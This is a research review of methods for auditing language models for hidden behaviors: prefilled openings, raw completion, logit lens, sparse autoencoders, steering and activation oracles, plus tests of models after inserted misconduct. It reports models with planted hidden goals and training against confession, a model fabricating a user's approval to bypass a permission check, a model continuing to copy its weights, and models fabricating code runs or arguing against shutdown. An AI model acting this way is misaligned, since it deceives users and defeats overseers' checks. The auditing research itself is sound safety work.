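| Chat and many varied raw completions | 58.0% |
| Chat and summaries from Petri, an automated auditing program | 30.9% |

The logit lens and sparse autoencoders helped little overall. Activation oracles, which are models trained to describe another model's activations in words, did better, but both they and the two steering tools did worse than the three best tools in the table.

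### Why plain prefilling added nothing

When the agent could write its own forced openings, it often chose words that the model would probably have used anyway. Such an opening can't change much. Take an opening s, a prompt x and a behavior B:

P(B | x, s) − P(B | x) = (1 − P(s | x)) · [ P(B | x, s) − P(B | x, not s) ]

If the model begins with s in 95% of its replies, the first factor is 0.05. Forcing s then changes the rate of B by at most 5 percentage points, so the agent learns little more than it would by asking the question normally. To learn something new, it has to choose an opening that the model rarely uses, but such openings can also introduce ideas into the model's answer.

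Language models seem to have trouble writing good openings. When the researchers built the training against confession, the model assigned to extract confessions wrote openings too weak to produce any, so they gave it a list of 15 to copy. The agent had no such list. It also gave up quickly on unfamiliar tools, and it never used raw completion in two thirds of the runs that offered it.

In the improved versions, which Sheshadri and colleagues call scaffolded, an auxiliary model does this work for the agent. The agent can suggest what to explore. The auxiliary model then writes 20 or 100 combinations of instructions, question and forced opening, runs them all, and returns the openings with their continuations. This raised the success rate from about 35% to 51.6%.

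It isn't clear how much of that 16-point gain comes from forcing the opening, because the scaffolded tool also supplies far more samples and more varied questions, written by a model that knows it is looking for a planted behavior. None of the 13 conditions gave the agent 100 varied questions with no forced opening, which would have helped separate these effects.

The package worked best on the model that opposes AI regulation. The model expresses skepticism only when a conversation turns to specific legislation, so an agent that doesn't raise the subject sees nothing unusual. In the version trained on documents and then given the milder training against confession, the agent found the behavior in one of 16 runs by chat alone, eight with sparse autoencoders, 14 with activation oracles, and 15 each with scaffolded prefilling and scaffolded raw completion. However, the researchers had used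 this model and 11 others to develop their tools, so a new model might not give such a clear result.

User-turn sampling was better for a behavior that depends on who is asking. One model gives only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers and treats everyone else normally. Chat rarely revealed this, and no white-box tool helped. Scaffolded user-turn sampling, which makes the model write the user's message, produced users who said they worked at Anthropic. The agent then compared how the model treated people from different companies. It found the favoritism in 15 of 16 runs on the version trained on documents and 14 of 16 on the version trained on demonstrations. Both versions had the milder training against confession.

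The second result is surprising because the demonstrations had trained the model only on the assistant's messages, yet it had apparently also learned what kind of user to expect. In both versions, the generated user supplied a hypothesis and the agent tested it with ordinary questions, so the model did not have to confess.

Giving the agent more material can also distract it. Petri's summaries helped the agent notice that a model defers to users who are wrong, which it found in 41 of 64 runs instead of 17. But with the summaries it recognized the animal-welfare behavior in only 37 of 64 runs, down from 60 with chat alone. Agents that read the summaries asked about a third as many questions of their own, and often pursued themes that Petri had raised, such as self-preservation.

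### Documents and demonstrations

The gains from scaffolding come mostly from the models trained on documents. On these models, scaffolded raw completion succeeded in 86.6% of runs after the milder training against confession and in 82.6% after KTO. The overall average was 58.0%, and each of the four kinds of training has 14 models, so the average for the models trained on demonstrations must be about 31%. On the models trained on demonstrations and then with KTO, nine of the 12 tools did worse than chat alone, and the best did 2.1 percentage points better.

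Part of the reason is probably that a model trained on documents can repeat them. Before it was trained not to confess, the rebuilt reward-model pleaser explained its habits by citing a University of Oxford study that exists only in the invented documents. Raw completion suits such a model especially well because it makes the model produce more text of the kind that planted the behavior. The documents are therefore easy to recover, but recovering them is a poor test of how well the method would work in auditing a model whose behavior nobody has written about.

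Models can sometimes describe behavior they learned only from examples. *Tell Me About Yourself* reports that models trained to make risky economic choices could say that they did so, although no training example described the policy. The 9% confession rate in *AuditBench* is consistent with this ability but suggests that it is unreliable. Forced openings brought out confessions in some of the demonstration-trained models that didn't confess reliably when asked, but only before the models were trained not to confess.

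Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) found a stronger way to elicit these descriptions in *Introspection Adapters*. They trained hundreds of models to have known behaviors, then trained a single small set of additional weights that makes each model describe its own behavior when asked. When they added these weights to the 56 *AuditBench* models, 50 gave a correct description at least once. Most of the models could therefore still describe their behavior, even though they had been trained not to confess it.

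An agent with this tool succeeded 59% of the time, compared with 53% for the next-best tool. Those figures use the older *AuditBench* results, so they aren't directly comparable with the 58.0% for scaffolded raw completion, but the lead may be small. Some of the reports are also false. On *AuditBench* models, 15.8% described some form of sandbagging, or deliberately performing badly, which those models had not learned to do.

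Forced openings can fail to reveal a behavior even when the model hasn't been trained not to confess it. Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, trained Qwen models of three sizes to favor one politician in narrow circumstances. The models did so in about 70% of test conversations where those circumstances held and almost never in others. The researchers then tried five techniques with 30 completions each. They forced openings both in the answer and in an imitation of private reasoning.

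None of the techniques detected anything when the auditor didn't know which politician the model favored, even if the auditor knew what circumstances triggered the behavior. Once the auditor knew the politician's name, simply asking worked in 7% to 17% of completions on the four main models. Forced openings worked only once in total, on a model trained without counterexamples, whose loyalty appeared in a wider range of circumstances. With 30 completions, zero successes are still consistent with a true rate of up to about 10%, so small differences between the techniques mean little. But forcing the opening clearly gave no large advantage.

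A likely explanation is that these models act on the loyalty only when the conversation contains certain evidence about the user. A forced opening changes only the assistant's words, so it doesn't add that evidence, and sampling more continuations of the same opening would not help.

### Confessing a behavior and showing it

In *AuditBench*, the agent could often find a model's hidden behavior without getting the model to confess. Some models flattered users, promoted themselves or tried to form an emotional bond in ordinary replies, so the agent could observe the behavior directly by chatting with them.

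When a model confesses to a behavior without displaying it, the confession is weaker evidence, because the model may be repeating a training document or just completing a sentence that assumes guilt. The judge in *AuditBench* can compare the confession with the planted behavior, which a real auditor can't do.

In *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026) found a separate problem that arises when a model does show a behavior after a forced opening. They trained five versions of Qwen3-8B to misbehave only when the developer's instructions suggest that nobody will review the reply. For example, one version then leaves out obvious dangers, and another argues against its own shutdown. For each version, they also trained a control model that behaves well whatever the instructions are.

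They tried five forced openings and five prompts that cast the model as some other character, and sampled 100 completions per model for each. A judge decided whether a neutral auditor would conclude that the model had shown the bad behavior. The rates for the models with a hidden behavior and for the controls were indistinguishable. The likelihood ratio was therefore about 1, so seeing the behavior after one of these openings should not change an auditor's estimate of whether the model has it as a hidden behavior. Without the controls, an auditor could easily have mistaken each display for evidence that it does.

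Kane and colleagues' own method distinguished the two groups. They fine-tuned each model on blatant examples of the behavior but allowed only a small share of the weights to change, typically 3% to 10%. Models that already had the hidden behavior learned to show it everywhere faster than the controls did. When too many weights could change, both groups learned it easily and the difference disappeared. The method doesn't require knowing what triggers the behavior, but the auditor must already have a particular behavior in mind and be able to fine-tune the model. Forced openings could help the auditor identify a behavior to test for.

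### From behaviors to a goal

A model may truthfully admit to habits without revealing the goal behind them. Shenoy and colleagues applied their adapter to the rebuilt model that aims to please reward models, and asked it 100 general questions. It admitted 16 of its 52 habits, compared with two without the adapter. One of the 16 was a habit that nobody had directly trained it to show. But it never said that it was trying to get high scores from a reward model.

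An auditor with that list would know that the model puts chocolate in recipes, writes numbers with needless decimal places and recommends films for no reason. These habits have nothing obvious in common, and only the goal explains them all. An auditor who knew the goal could also predict, as the list alone would not allow, how the model would behave if it learned of a new mistake in reward models. The auditor could test this by telling the model about an invented mistake and checking whether the model starts to exploit it.

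Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues ran a test of this kind. They showed the model news articles, one of which attributed a new preference either to a reward model or to somebody else, such as a mathematician. A model that has the goal of pleasing reward models should follow the preference more often when it is attributed to a reward model. In the original audit's model, a version of Claude Haiku, that difference grew by 11 percentage points over training. In the Llama replica it grew only slightly, with largely overlapping margins of error. The replica did exploit mistakes that it had read about but never practiced exploiting, so it had learned more than a list of separate habits, but the evidence for a general goal is weaker. Even if a forced opening had made the replica confess to that goal, the confession would not have shown how far the goal guided its behavior.

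### Planted and natural behaviors

These tests matter for real audits only if planted behaviors resemble the ones that arise by accident. Sheshadri and colleagues warn that their models may be unusually easy to audit, because narrow fine-tuning changes a small, readable part of a model's internal representations. A behavior that emerges gradually over a long training run may be more diffuse. But some natural behaviors could be easier to bring out than those in *AuditBench*, because developers don't normally train a model to avoid confessing a particular flaw when it completes a forced opening.

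A behavior that arises naturally may also come without any self-description. *auditing games for sandbagging paper*, a post about a study of models that deliberately underperform, raises the possibility that real sandbagging models would not think of themselves as sandbagging. In that case, only observing the behavior would reveal it. Forced openings worked best on models trained on documents, which are probably the worst guide to such cases.

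One remedy is to plant behaviors the way they might arise in practice. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* argues that findings are more likely to carry over when a test model has roughly the same training history as the model it represents. For a coding assistant that fakes test results, this would mean using reinforcement learning on tasks that reward faking, without training on documents about assistants that cheat.

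Researchers can also study behaviors that nobody planted. Kane and colleagues did this with Gemma 3 27B, which expresses apparent distress after several turns of conversation, and with Qwen3.6-35B, which sometimes claims to have run code that it never ran. When training could change only 5% of the adjustable weights, Qwen's score for fabricated code runs was 64% of its score when training could change all of them. The figure was 0% for angry outbursts and for recommending hard drugs, which an extensive search of prompts had never found in this model. They compared their method with forced openings only on models with planted behaviors, so these results don't show how well forced openings would reveal unplanted ones. Gemma's apparent distress and Qwen's fabricated code runs would suit such a test, because ordinary sampling on the right prompts can confirm them.

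## What do the logit lens and steering show that a forced opening does not?

Training a model not to confess can make forced openings useless while leaving the information in the model. An auditor who has the weights can look for it in the activations, the numbers the model computes while producing each token. The auditor can read these numbers with the logit lens and similar methods, or change them by steering and see how the output changes.

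### Predictions from the middle of the model

A transformer represents each token as a vector, a long list of numbers, and passes it through a stack of layers. Each layer adds something to the vector, partly by drawing on the vectors of earlier tokens. Gemma 2 9B has 42 layers, and its vectors have 3,584 numbers each. Write h_ℓ(t) for the vector at token t after layer ℓ, and L for the last layer. To predict the next token, the model first rescales the last vector, which is the normalization step. It then multiplies the result by the unembedding matrix U, which has one row for each token in the vocabulary, and turns the scores into probabilities:

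p(next token) = softmax( U · norm(h_L(t)) )

The logit lens applies the same steps to an earlier layer:

p_ℓ(next token) = softmax( U · norm(h_ℓ(t)) )

The logit lens shows the prediction the model would make if the remaining layers added nothing. This prediction can include a word that later layers suppress. A forced opening can't reveal that word while the suppression holds, because the continuation comes from the last layer.

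The logit lens gives only single tokens, so it can show "gold" but not an aim such as pleasing a reward model. Training fits the unembedding matrix to the last layer, so its output for earlier layers can be meaningless. Cywiński and colleagues also tried comparing the activations directly with the model's input embedding for each token, without normalization or unembedding. This can reveal a concept that is active at that point even if it isn't a likely next word. In the model that hides the user's gender, though, it sometimes returned words for both genders.

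A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that rewrites an activation h as a combination of features. In the standard design, it computes the strength a of each feature and then rebuilds the activation from them:

a = ReLU(W₁h + b₁),  ĥ = W₂a + b₂

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Training minimizes ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ · Σ a(f), summed over all features f. The first term penalizes reconstruction error, and the second penalizes active features, so only a few are active at a time. A person or another model then has to work out what each feature stands for, usually from the texts that activate it most.

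Some features are active almost everywhere and say little about a secret. Cywiński and colleagues therefore ranked features by

score(f) = (average strength of f on the chosen tokens) · log(1/d(f))

where d(f) is the share of tokens in ordinary text on which the feature is active. A feature active on half of all tokens has its strength multiplied by 0.7, and one active on a thousandth of them by 6.9.

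### Twenty secret words

Before the study of three planted secrets, the same group tried these methods on the guessing game alone. In *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained 20 versions of Gemma 2 9B, each with its own one-token secret word. In the training conversations, the assistant gave hints over three to five turns and the user never guessed correctly, so the secret word never appeared.

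The hidden word was often visible inside the model. In the version hiding "smile", the logit lens gave it a high probability around layers 30 to 37 while the model wrote a hint. The peaks tended to come at tokens like "a" and "the", where a noun could follow. The researchers averaged the lens probabilities at layer 32 over the whole reply, removed the words the model had written, and took the top candidates. With the sparse autoencoder, they took the features with the highest average activation.

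They used ten prompts per model. The table gives the share of the 20 words that each method found at least once, and the share of all attempts that were correct.

| Method | Words found at least once | Correct attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Asking for the word | 0% | 0% |
| Prompts designed to trick the model | 17.5% | 2.4% |
| Forced opening, no earlier conversation | 15% | 2.0% |
| Forced opening after three turns of the game | 70% | 57.5% |
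| Another model guessing from the hints | 95% | 54.5% |
| Logit lens, one guess | 35% | 16.5% |
| Logit lens, five guesses | 75% | 35% |
| Sparse autoencoder, one guess | 35% | 12% |
| Sparse autoencoder, five guesses | 55% | 35% |

With one guess each, the logit lens was right about eight times as often as a forced opening without a conversation. But after three turns of play, the forced opening was right more than half the time. Those turns put hints into the context, and another model could guess the word from hints about as often. The tested model may therefore have partly inferred the word from its own hints instead of revealing what it had learned. This problem also affects the lens to some extent, because a model that reads its own hints may represent the word as a result of inferring it from them.

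### Traces in unrelated text

The models in that study had trained only on the game. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) showed that narrow training can leave a trace in a model's activations even on unrelated text, so the group mixed in ordinary chat for its later study.

Their method compares a model before and after fine-tuning. They fed 10,000 samples of ordinary web text to both versions and recorded the activations at the middle layer for the first five tokens. For each position j, they averaged the difference:

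δ(j) = average over texts x of [ h_tuned(x, j) − h_original(x, j) ]

These are the first tokens of the text that the model reads, not of a reply. The model has seen almost nothing at that point, so the difference is mostly something that the tuned model adds regardless of what it reads.

To see what δ represented, they used the logit lens and a related method, Patchscope, which inserts the vector into a prompt that otherwise repeats tokens and records the model's next prediction. They also added a multiple of δ to the activations while the tuned model answered ordinary requests, using the largest multiple that kept the text coherent. One version of Qwen 2.5 7B had acquired a preference for cats from training on number sequences. For this model, Patchscope gave the tokens "cat", "tiger" and "kitty". When asked for a joke about a barista and a physicist, the steered model started writing about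 coffee and cats.

They tested 33 models with known training, from 1 to 32 billion parameters. Depending on the type of model, 20% to 80% of the top 20 Patchscope tokens were relevant to the training topic. An agent with these results and five chances to question the models identified the broad aim of the training for 91% of them. An agent that could only question the models did so for 39%, even with 50 chances. The first agent worked out most of the details of the training for 30% of the models, compared with 1% for the second.

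Minder and colleagues think that the trace is a form of overfitting. If every training example is about cake, a model can predict the examples better by making everything slightly more about cake. They tested this by replacing the part of the tuned model's activations that lies along δ with the corresponding part from the original model:

h_new = P · h_original + (I − P) · h_tuned,  P = δδᵀ / ‖δ‖²

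The matrix P keeps only the component along δ. Replacing that component made all three tested models worse at predicting the training documents. It made two of them better at predicting unrelated text, as overfitting would imply. In the third, Gemma 3 1B, replacing any direction did some damage, so the test on unrelated text was inconclusive.

Adding unrelated text to the training mostly removed the trace. One unrelated sample for every ten training samples reduced it considerably, and with equal amounts the agent could no longer reliably identify the aim. A model that favors its training topic in every context predicts unrelated samples badly, so training on them discourages this bias. The added text also made some models, especially Llama 3.2 1B, learn the intended false facts less well.

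Ordinary chat training, which covers many topics, left little or no trace. Minder and colleagues therefore warn that narrowly trained test models may be poor stand-ins for real ones, and recommend mixing in as much unrelated data as possible. This warning also applies to the May 2025 logit lens results. Activation readings can still be useful, since the lens helped a great deal in the later study when the model was giving hints. But an auditor can't expect to read a real model's secret from its activations on arbitrary text.

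### Readings depend on what the model is doing

In *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, Bersia and Gaintseva (2026) trained versions of Qwen3-8B to hide one of five words. Some learned to give hints about the word and others to refuse questions about it. To measure how much the situation matters, the researchers recorded activations while the models gave hints, refused, wrote uninformative text, thought about the word without saying it, or answered an unrelated request.

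The researchers applied the logit lens to the average difference between the trained and original models. The hidden word ranked high when the cooperative models gave hints. It was much harder to find during refusals and unrelated replies, and in some of those cases the strict models' readings were close to those from shuffled labels. Asking a model to think about its secret often worked better than asking it to reveal it, even when the model refused.

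The auditor can use this to choose prompts, but it doesn't solve the problem for a behavior nobody suspects. In *AuditBench*, the logit lens and sparse autoencoder tools read activations on 50 generic questions. For a model that writes the expected test results into its code, the autoencoder returned features about the input and output formats of programming problems. Sheshadri and colleagues found that the agent still failed to identify the behavior, because it followed up with general questions about puzzles and code. A forced opening at least gives the auditor a sentence to read, whereas the auditor still has to interpret a list of features.

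### Noise and steering

The simplest way to alter activations is to add random noise to them:

h′ = h + ε, with ε drawn from N(0, σ²I)

Adding noise might expose a secret because the training to conceal it may break more easily than the knowledge itself. But noise pushes equally in all directions. In 3,584 dimensions, noise with standard deviation σ in each dimension has a total length of about 60σ, but its component along any one direction is only about σ. Most of the disturbance is therefore unrelated to the secret, which may be why noise helped Cywiński and colleagues so little. It sometimes worked by making the model treat a demand for the secret as an ordinary request and give a hint.

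Steering pushes in a chosen direction. The researcher runs the model on two sets of texts that differ in some respect, averages the activations of each set at one layer, and subtracts:

v = average of h_ℓ over set A − average of h_ℓ over set B

The researcher adds a multiple of this vector to the model's activations as it writes, h′_ℓ(t) = h_ℓ(t) + αv, which should make the output more like set A. Researchers can also remove a direction. Removing the direction associated with refusals makes models answer more questions in general.

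Sheshadri and colleagues used forced openings to build one of the two steering vectors in *AuditBench*. They took a few questions q, each with an opening s designed to elicit a confession, and paired each with the same question and a bland opening g, such as "I'd be happy to help with that." They recorded the activations at the last token of each opening, at layer 40 of the 80 in Llama 3.3 70B, and averaged the differences:

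v = average over pairs of [ h₄₀(q, s) − h₄₀(q, g) ]

The tool adds 1.25 times this vector at every token, including those in the user's question. The agent sees the steered reply next to the normal one. Steering is in effect an attempt to reproduce, without the words, what a confession-eliciting opening does inside the model, so the model writes the whole reply itself.

The vector can still reflect problems in the researcher's wording, because it contains everything that distinguishes the two kinds of opening on average, such as the imitation of private notes or the assumption that there is a secret goal. Averaging over a few pairs removes what is peculiar to one opening but keeps what they all share, so if every opening presupposes guilt, the vector may include that assumption too.

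The second tool used an honesty vector, made from two texts that differed only in the assistant's last message, which was honest in one and deceptive in the other. The researchers again took the difference at the last token and added 0.75 times the result. They had picked both strengths using 12 development models, because stronger steering produced more evidence but less coherent replies. They also tried vectors for personas such as a pirate, a paranoid speaker and a cartoonish villain, but these worked less well and weren't included in the final set of tools.

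Activation oracles and the vector made from forced openings were the two strongest white-box tools. Each did better than chat alone on eight of the 14 behaviors. The honesty vector lowered the agent's success rate to 22.3%, from 35.5% with chat alone. Steered models often confessed to kinds of misalignment they did not have, and the agent spent its time investigating these false leads.

A model that was only more honest would deny faults it didn't have. The vector probably also captured something else, perhaps a readiness to admit things, since the honest message in such a pair often discloses what the deceptive one hides. Because the vector came from only one pair of texts, it could also reflect incidental differences between them. Steering a control model with no hidden behavior would show whether the vector produces confessions by itself.

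How well the white-box tools worked depended on how the tested model had been trained. On models trained on documents and then given the milder training against confession, the five white-box tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. On models trained on demonstrations and then given the same milder training, they made almost no difference. After the stronger training against confession, they did 3 to 4 percentage points worse than chat alone on both kinds of model. Reading activations therefore did not reliably get around training that had made forced openings fail, at least with an agent this weak.

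### Asking another model what the activations mean

An activation oracle is a language model that answers questions about another model's activations. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, made each oracle from a copy of the model it was meant to read. The oracle receives a question preceded by placeholder tokens, one for each activation. After the oracle's second layer, the researchers add the activation vᵢ to the oracle's own vector hᵢ at the matching placeholder:

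hᵢ′ = hᵢ + ‖hᵢ‖ · vᵢ / ‖vᵢ‖

The scaling gives the added vector the same length as the one already there, so activations from different layers all fit.

The oracle trained on about a million examples of three kinds. It answered questions about instructions that the other model had received, answered yes-or-no questions about texts, and predicted up to 20 tokens before or after the ones whose activations it saw. All the activations came from the original model, so the oracle had not trained on any from a model with a planted secret.

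The oracle named the secret word 21% of the time on direct demands for it, about three times as often as the best method in the earlier comparison. It scored 59% on the encoded instruction, better than the other white-box methods but far below forced openings. Karvonen and colleagues caution that the oracle often guesses, since it was not trained to express uncertainty.

Comparing repeated answers helps filter out guesses. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues, 2026) tested this on the secret-word task, where single answers were right 46.6% of the time. When the researchers drew ten answers and accepted one only if at least eight agreed, the accepted answers were right 94.3% of the time, but only 19.4% of cases reached that level of agreement.

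An oracle can also answer correctly without reading anything hidden. Activations contain a lot of information about the nearby text, so the oracle may reconstruct that text and answer from it, as anyone with the transcript could. Researchers call this text inversion. Torrielli, Barmina and colleagues (2026), in *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders*, ruled it out in one case. They gave identical prompts to models that hid the words "moon", "ship" and "snow", and none of these words were in the prompts. The model's own word appeared in descriptions of its activations at 12% to 25% of positions, and another model's word at 2.8% at most. Because the text was the same for every model, the information must have come from the activations.

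These descriptions came from a newer kind of reader, the natural language autoencoder. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one model to describe an activation h in words z and a second model R to rebuild the activation from the description alone. Training reduces the error ‖h − R(z)‖². The first model isn't asked a question about the activation, so it has one less cue for guessing. If an auditor asks an oracle whether a model thinks the user is Russian, the oracle may say "yes" just because the question makes that answer plausible. It is harder to explain a mention of Russian as this kind of guess when it appears in an unprompted description.

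Unprompted descriptions still contain many false details. For example, a description of text about Korean royal records named a chronicle that the text didn't mention. Broad themes and claims that recurred at several tokens were more reliable. Good reconstruction doesn't guarantee a true description. *How robust are natural language autoencoders* reports that a version whose training began with implausible statements reconstructed activations nearly as well as a normal one, although 99.3% of its statements were implausible.

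Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also applied their method to the original audit's model, a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that aims to please reward models. Without searching the training data, an agent that could chat with the model and read these descriptions found that the model knew its habits exploited known mistakes of reward models. For example, when the model put chocolate into a recipe, some descriptions called this a known bias of reward models.

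However, some descriptions named the invented Oxford study even on generic prompts, so they may partly reflect memory of the training documents. The describing model also started as a copy of the audited model, so it could have known the study from its own weights. The descriptions varied by layer. A describing model trained on the layer two thirds of the way through the audited model mentioned specific biases but not reward models.

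An oracle trained to read activations can also learn to leave things out. Bersia and Gaintseva found that training an oracle on one secret-keeping model's activations made it worse at reading that model, though they had expected it to become especially good at this. On the cooperative models trained only on the game, an ordinary oracle named the word 94% of the time. The rate was 71% for oracles trained on a model hiding a different word, and 35% for those trained on a model hiding the same word. The word was still detectable inside the oracle, but the oracle's later layers suppressed it. Repeating the question wouldn't fix this, because the errors are consistent. Comparing several oracles with different training would be a better check.

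### What each method changes

The methods differ in how much they disturb the tested model and in what the auditor gets to see.

| Method | What changes in the tested model | What the auditor reads | A typical error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forced opening | The first words of the reply | The continuation | The wording invites the result |
| Logit lens or sparse autoencoder | Nothing | Words or features | The concept isn't active on this text |
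| Activation oracle | Nothing | Another model's answer | A confident guess or a blind spot |
| Noise | Activations, at random | The altered reply | Incoherent text |
| Steering | Activations at every token, in one direction | The altered reply | The vector creates the behavior |

A forced opening can't change how the model processes the user's message, because in these models each token's activations depend only on that token and the ones before it. Steering at every token does change it. Steering can also produce combinations of activations that no text would produce, and it isn't clear what we can infer about the model's behavior in use from its behavior in such a state. After a forced opening, the model still computes every activation in the ordinary way from a sequence of tokens, even if that sequence is unlikely.

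Reading activations can also show what was going on while the model wrote its own reply. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used this to look for signs that Claude Opus 4.6 suspected it was being tested. They took descriptions of the activations at 50 random tokens in each reply and counted the reply if any description referred to a test. The share of replies counted was above 5% on ten of 16 evaluations, and in seven of those ten the model never voiced the suspicion in its text. In ordinary coding sessions the rate was 4%. When the researchers made test prompts more realistic, the rate stayed the same or fell.

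An auditor could instead ask the model afterwards whether it was in a test, or force it to begin a sentence about that. But the model could then infer the answer from the conversation, even if it hadn't done so while responding. This is a problem for forced openings whenever the auditor wants to know what the model was representing at an earlier moment, but not when the auditor only wants to know whether it can produce a fact.

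The readings aren't a reliable measure of how strongly a model suspects a test, either. In a scenario that tempts the model to commit blackmail, this suspicion appeared more often in the model's own text than in the descriptions. The 50 tokens were a small sample of a long reply and could easily have missed the relevant passage.

### When two methods agree

Agreement between the two methods is the strongest evidence when they would go wrong for different reasons. Suppose an auditor gives a hypothesis a 10% chance, and each method produces a result that is ten times more likely if the hypothesis is true than if it is false. The first result raises the probability to 53%. The second raises it to 92% if the methods' errors are independent, but leaves it at 53% if the second method would repeat any mistake of the first.

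*AuditBench* derives its steering vector from forced openings, so a confession under that vector adds little to a confession after those openings, because both may come from the same presupposition. The logit lens and a sparse autoencoder are also not fully independent when applied to the same activation. The evidence would be more persuasive if a neutral forced opening produced "gold", the logit lens showed "gold" while the model gave a hint in another conversation, and neither result appeared in the original model.

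Disagreement between the lens and a forced opening can be informative too. If the lens shows a word that the model never writes after a forced opening, training may have suppressed the word at the output, as seems to have happened with the secret-word models. If the opening produces a fact that the lens didn't show during a refusal, the auditor can read the activations at the end of the opening, just before the answer, where the model is more likely to be using the fact.

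Even when several readings agree that a concept is present, the model may not be using it. Steering can test whether it is. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues asked Claude Opus 4.6 for a random odd number, with instructions implying that even numbers would earn a reward. It nearly always gave an even number without mentioning the reward. Descriptions of its activations did mention the reward, so the researchers edited the descriptions to say that even numbers brought a penalty, and used the reconstructing model to turn the edit into a steering vector. Adding this vector at a single token of the instructions made the model give odd numbers much more often, and a random vector had less effect. This supports the view that the reward affected the choice, which neither the descriptions nor a forced confession could have established alone.

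## Can it test what a model would do after it has begun to misbehave?

A coding agent can take dozens of actions before anyone checks its work, so it matters what the agent does after a wrong step. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which are one model with two sets of safeguards, gives an example from the company's own use. Fable 5.1 needed computing power for an experiment and could get it by deleting another job, but the deletion required the user's explicit approval. The model passed the check by supplying a made-up quotation in which the user gave permission.

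An evaluator would want to know whether a model that has done this goes further, goes back to what it is allowed to do, or tells the user. Waiting for such cases is slow. Anthropic saw workarounds of this kind in fewer than one in 10,000 of the completions it monitored, and at that rate an evaluator would need at least 30,000 completions for a 95% chance of seeing one. Evaluators therefore write finished assistant turns in which the model appears to have already misbehaved, put them in the conversation history, and let the model take the next turn.

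### Tests that start clean

The alternative is to give a model an opportunity to misbehave and see whether it does. Researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, did this in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026). They tested Claude Opus 4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 and a pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5. Each played a research assistant inside an AI company, while another model simulated the user and the tools' output. The researchers varied the purpose of the research, the task, whether the work would change the tested model, and whether a user was present. They chose some purposes that a model might object to, such as making AI models less inclined to preserve themselves.

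Souly and colleagues found no sabotage. An automated judge flagged a small share of the conversations, but the researchers read a sample of these and found only false alarms. Opus 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 often refused, sometimes on the grounds that a model should not help to train itself. A refusal ends the task before there is anything to sabotage, so it doesn't show what the model would do if it had already begun to misbehave. The researchers also caution that a model might sabotage research only when it was confident that nobody would catch it.

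Realism was also a problem. On ordinary coding tasks, the models could barely tell the simulation from the institute's real sessions, and even the best was right only 62% of the time. They recognized the sabotage scenarios as tests much more easily, often because the situations were so sensitive. The researchers think this may be partly unavoidable, since models rarely do such high-stakes work in real use. A history full of misconduct is likely to look even more like a test.

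### Five hundred histories of misconduct

Wang and colleagues report a test that starts after the misbehavior has begun. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote histories of AI agents that copy model weights to outside servers, sabotage research or read data without permission. The program refined each history until Claude Sonnet 4 judged it realistic. The finished histories include details such as failed commands and recoveries.

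For each of 500 histories, the researchers located the messages that showed misconduct, picked one at random from the last quarter of these, and cut the history just before it. The tested model received the shortened history and the same tools, and wrote one message. Claude Sonnet 4 then graded whether the message continued the misconduct and whether it acknowledged that the earlier actions were wrong. A model could pass the first check by returning to the user's legitimate task without acknowledging the misconduct.

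GPT-5.2 avoided continuing in about 94% of cases, Claude Haiku 4.5 in 92%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 76%, and the much older Claude 3 Haiku in 58%. Wang and colleagues found that a model's release date predicted its result better than its size did. They suggest that Haiku 4.5 did better than the larger Sonnet 4.5 because its safety training was more recent. But Anthropic released the two models only about two weeks apart, so recency alone can hardly explain the 16-point gap.

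Most models acknowledged the earlier misconduct less than 10% of the time. Claude Opus 4.5 did so most often, at about 48%, compared with 38% for Haiku 4.5 and 17% for Sonnet 4.5. Haiku 4.5 therefore stopped misbehaving without mentioning the misconduct in at least 54% of the histories. If an agent has already copied private data to an outside server and returns to its task without saying so, the data stays there and the user does not know.

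Could a model with bad aims pass this test by pretending? It would have to stop or confess in the planted histories but never in its own. Suppose it can't tell them apart, and that at each step it reports earlier misconduct with probability f. The chance that it gets through n steps of real misconduct without reporting itself is

(1 − f)ⁿ

If f is 38%, as it is for Haiku 4.5, the chance of getting through ten steps is below 1%. This assumes that the steps are independent, which is doubtful. A model may report every time in some scenarios and never in others, and one reply per history isn't enough to tell which. The argument also fails if the model recognizes that it didn't take the inserted actions, as some recent models often do when asked.

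Wang and colleagues list four possible reasons why newer models do better. They may be more inclined to return to good behavior, or better at recognizing that an action exceeded what the user had asked for. They may also have noticed that someone inserted the history, or that the whole scenario is a test. Either of the last two would make the scores a misleading measure of alignment. An evaluator could check whether a model recognizes the misconduct by presenting the same history as another agent's work and asking whether any action was out of bounds. If the model identifies the misconduct there but continues it in its own turn, a failure to recognize it doesn't explain why the model continued.

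After this test, Kirk and colleagues developed a similar one for their 2026 study of whether AI models would sabotage AI safety research.

### Prefilled turns in system cards

Wang and colleagues recount a related test from Anthropic's 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4, the report on the model's abilities and risks published with its release. Once the model believed it had begun copying its own weights to an outside server, it generally continued copying them. Anthropic interpreted this as excessive deference, in which the model treats its past self as a user whose lead it should follow. The company's ordinary training did little to penalize the behavior.

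Anthropic now includes inserted turns in a broad automated audit. For the September 2026 card, Anthropic had an investigator model conduct about 4,100 sessions with each tested model, based on about 2,100 scenario descriptions. The investigator can write the tested model's earlier turns, rewind the conversation, and simulate users and tools. A judge model then scores each session on several dozen measures. One measure, full-turn prefill susceptibility, covers concerning behavior after the investigator inserts harmful turns in the tested model's voice.

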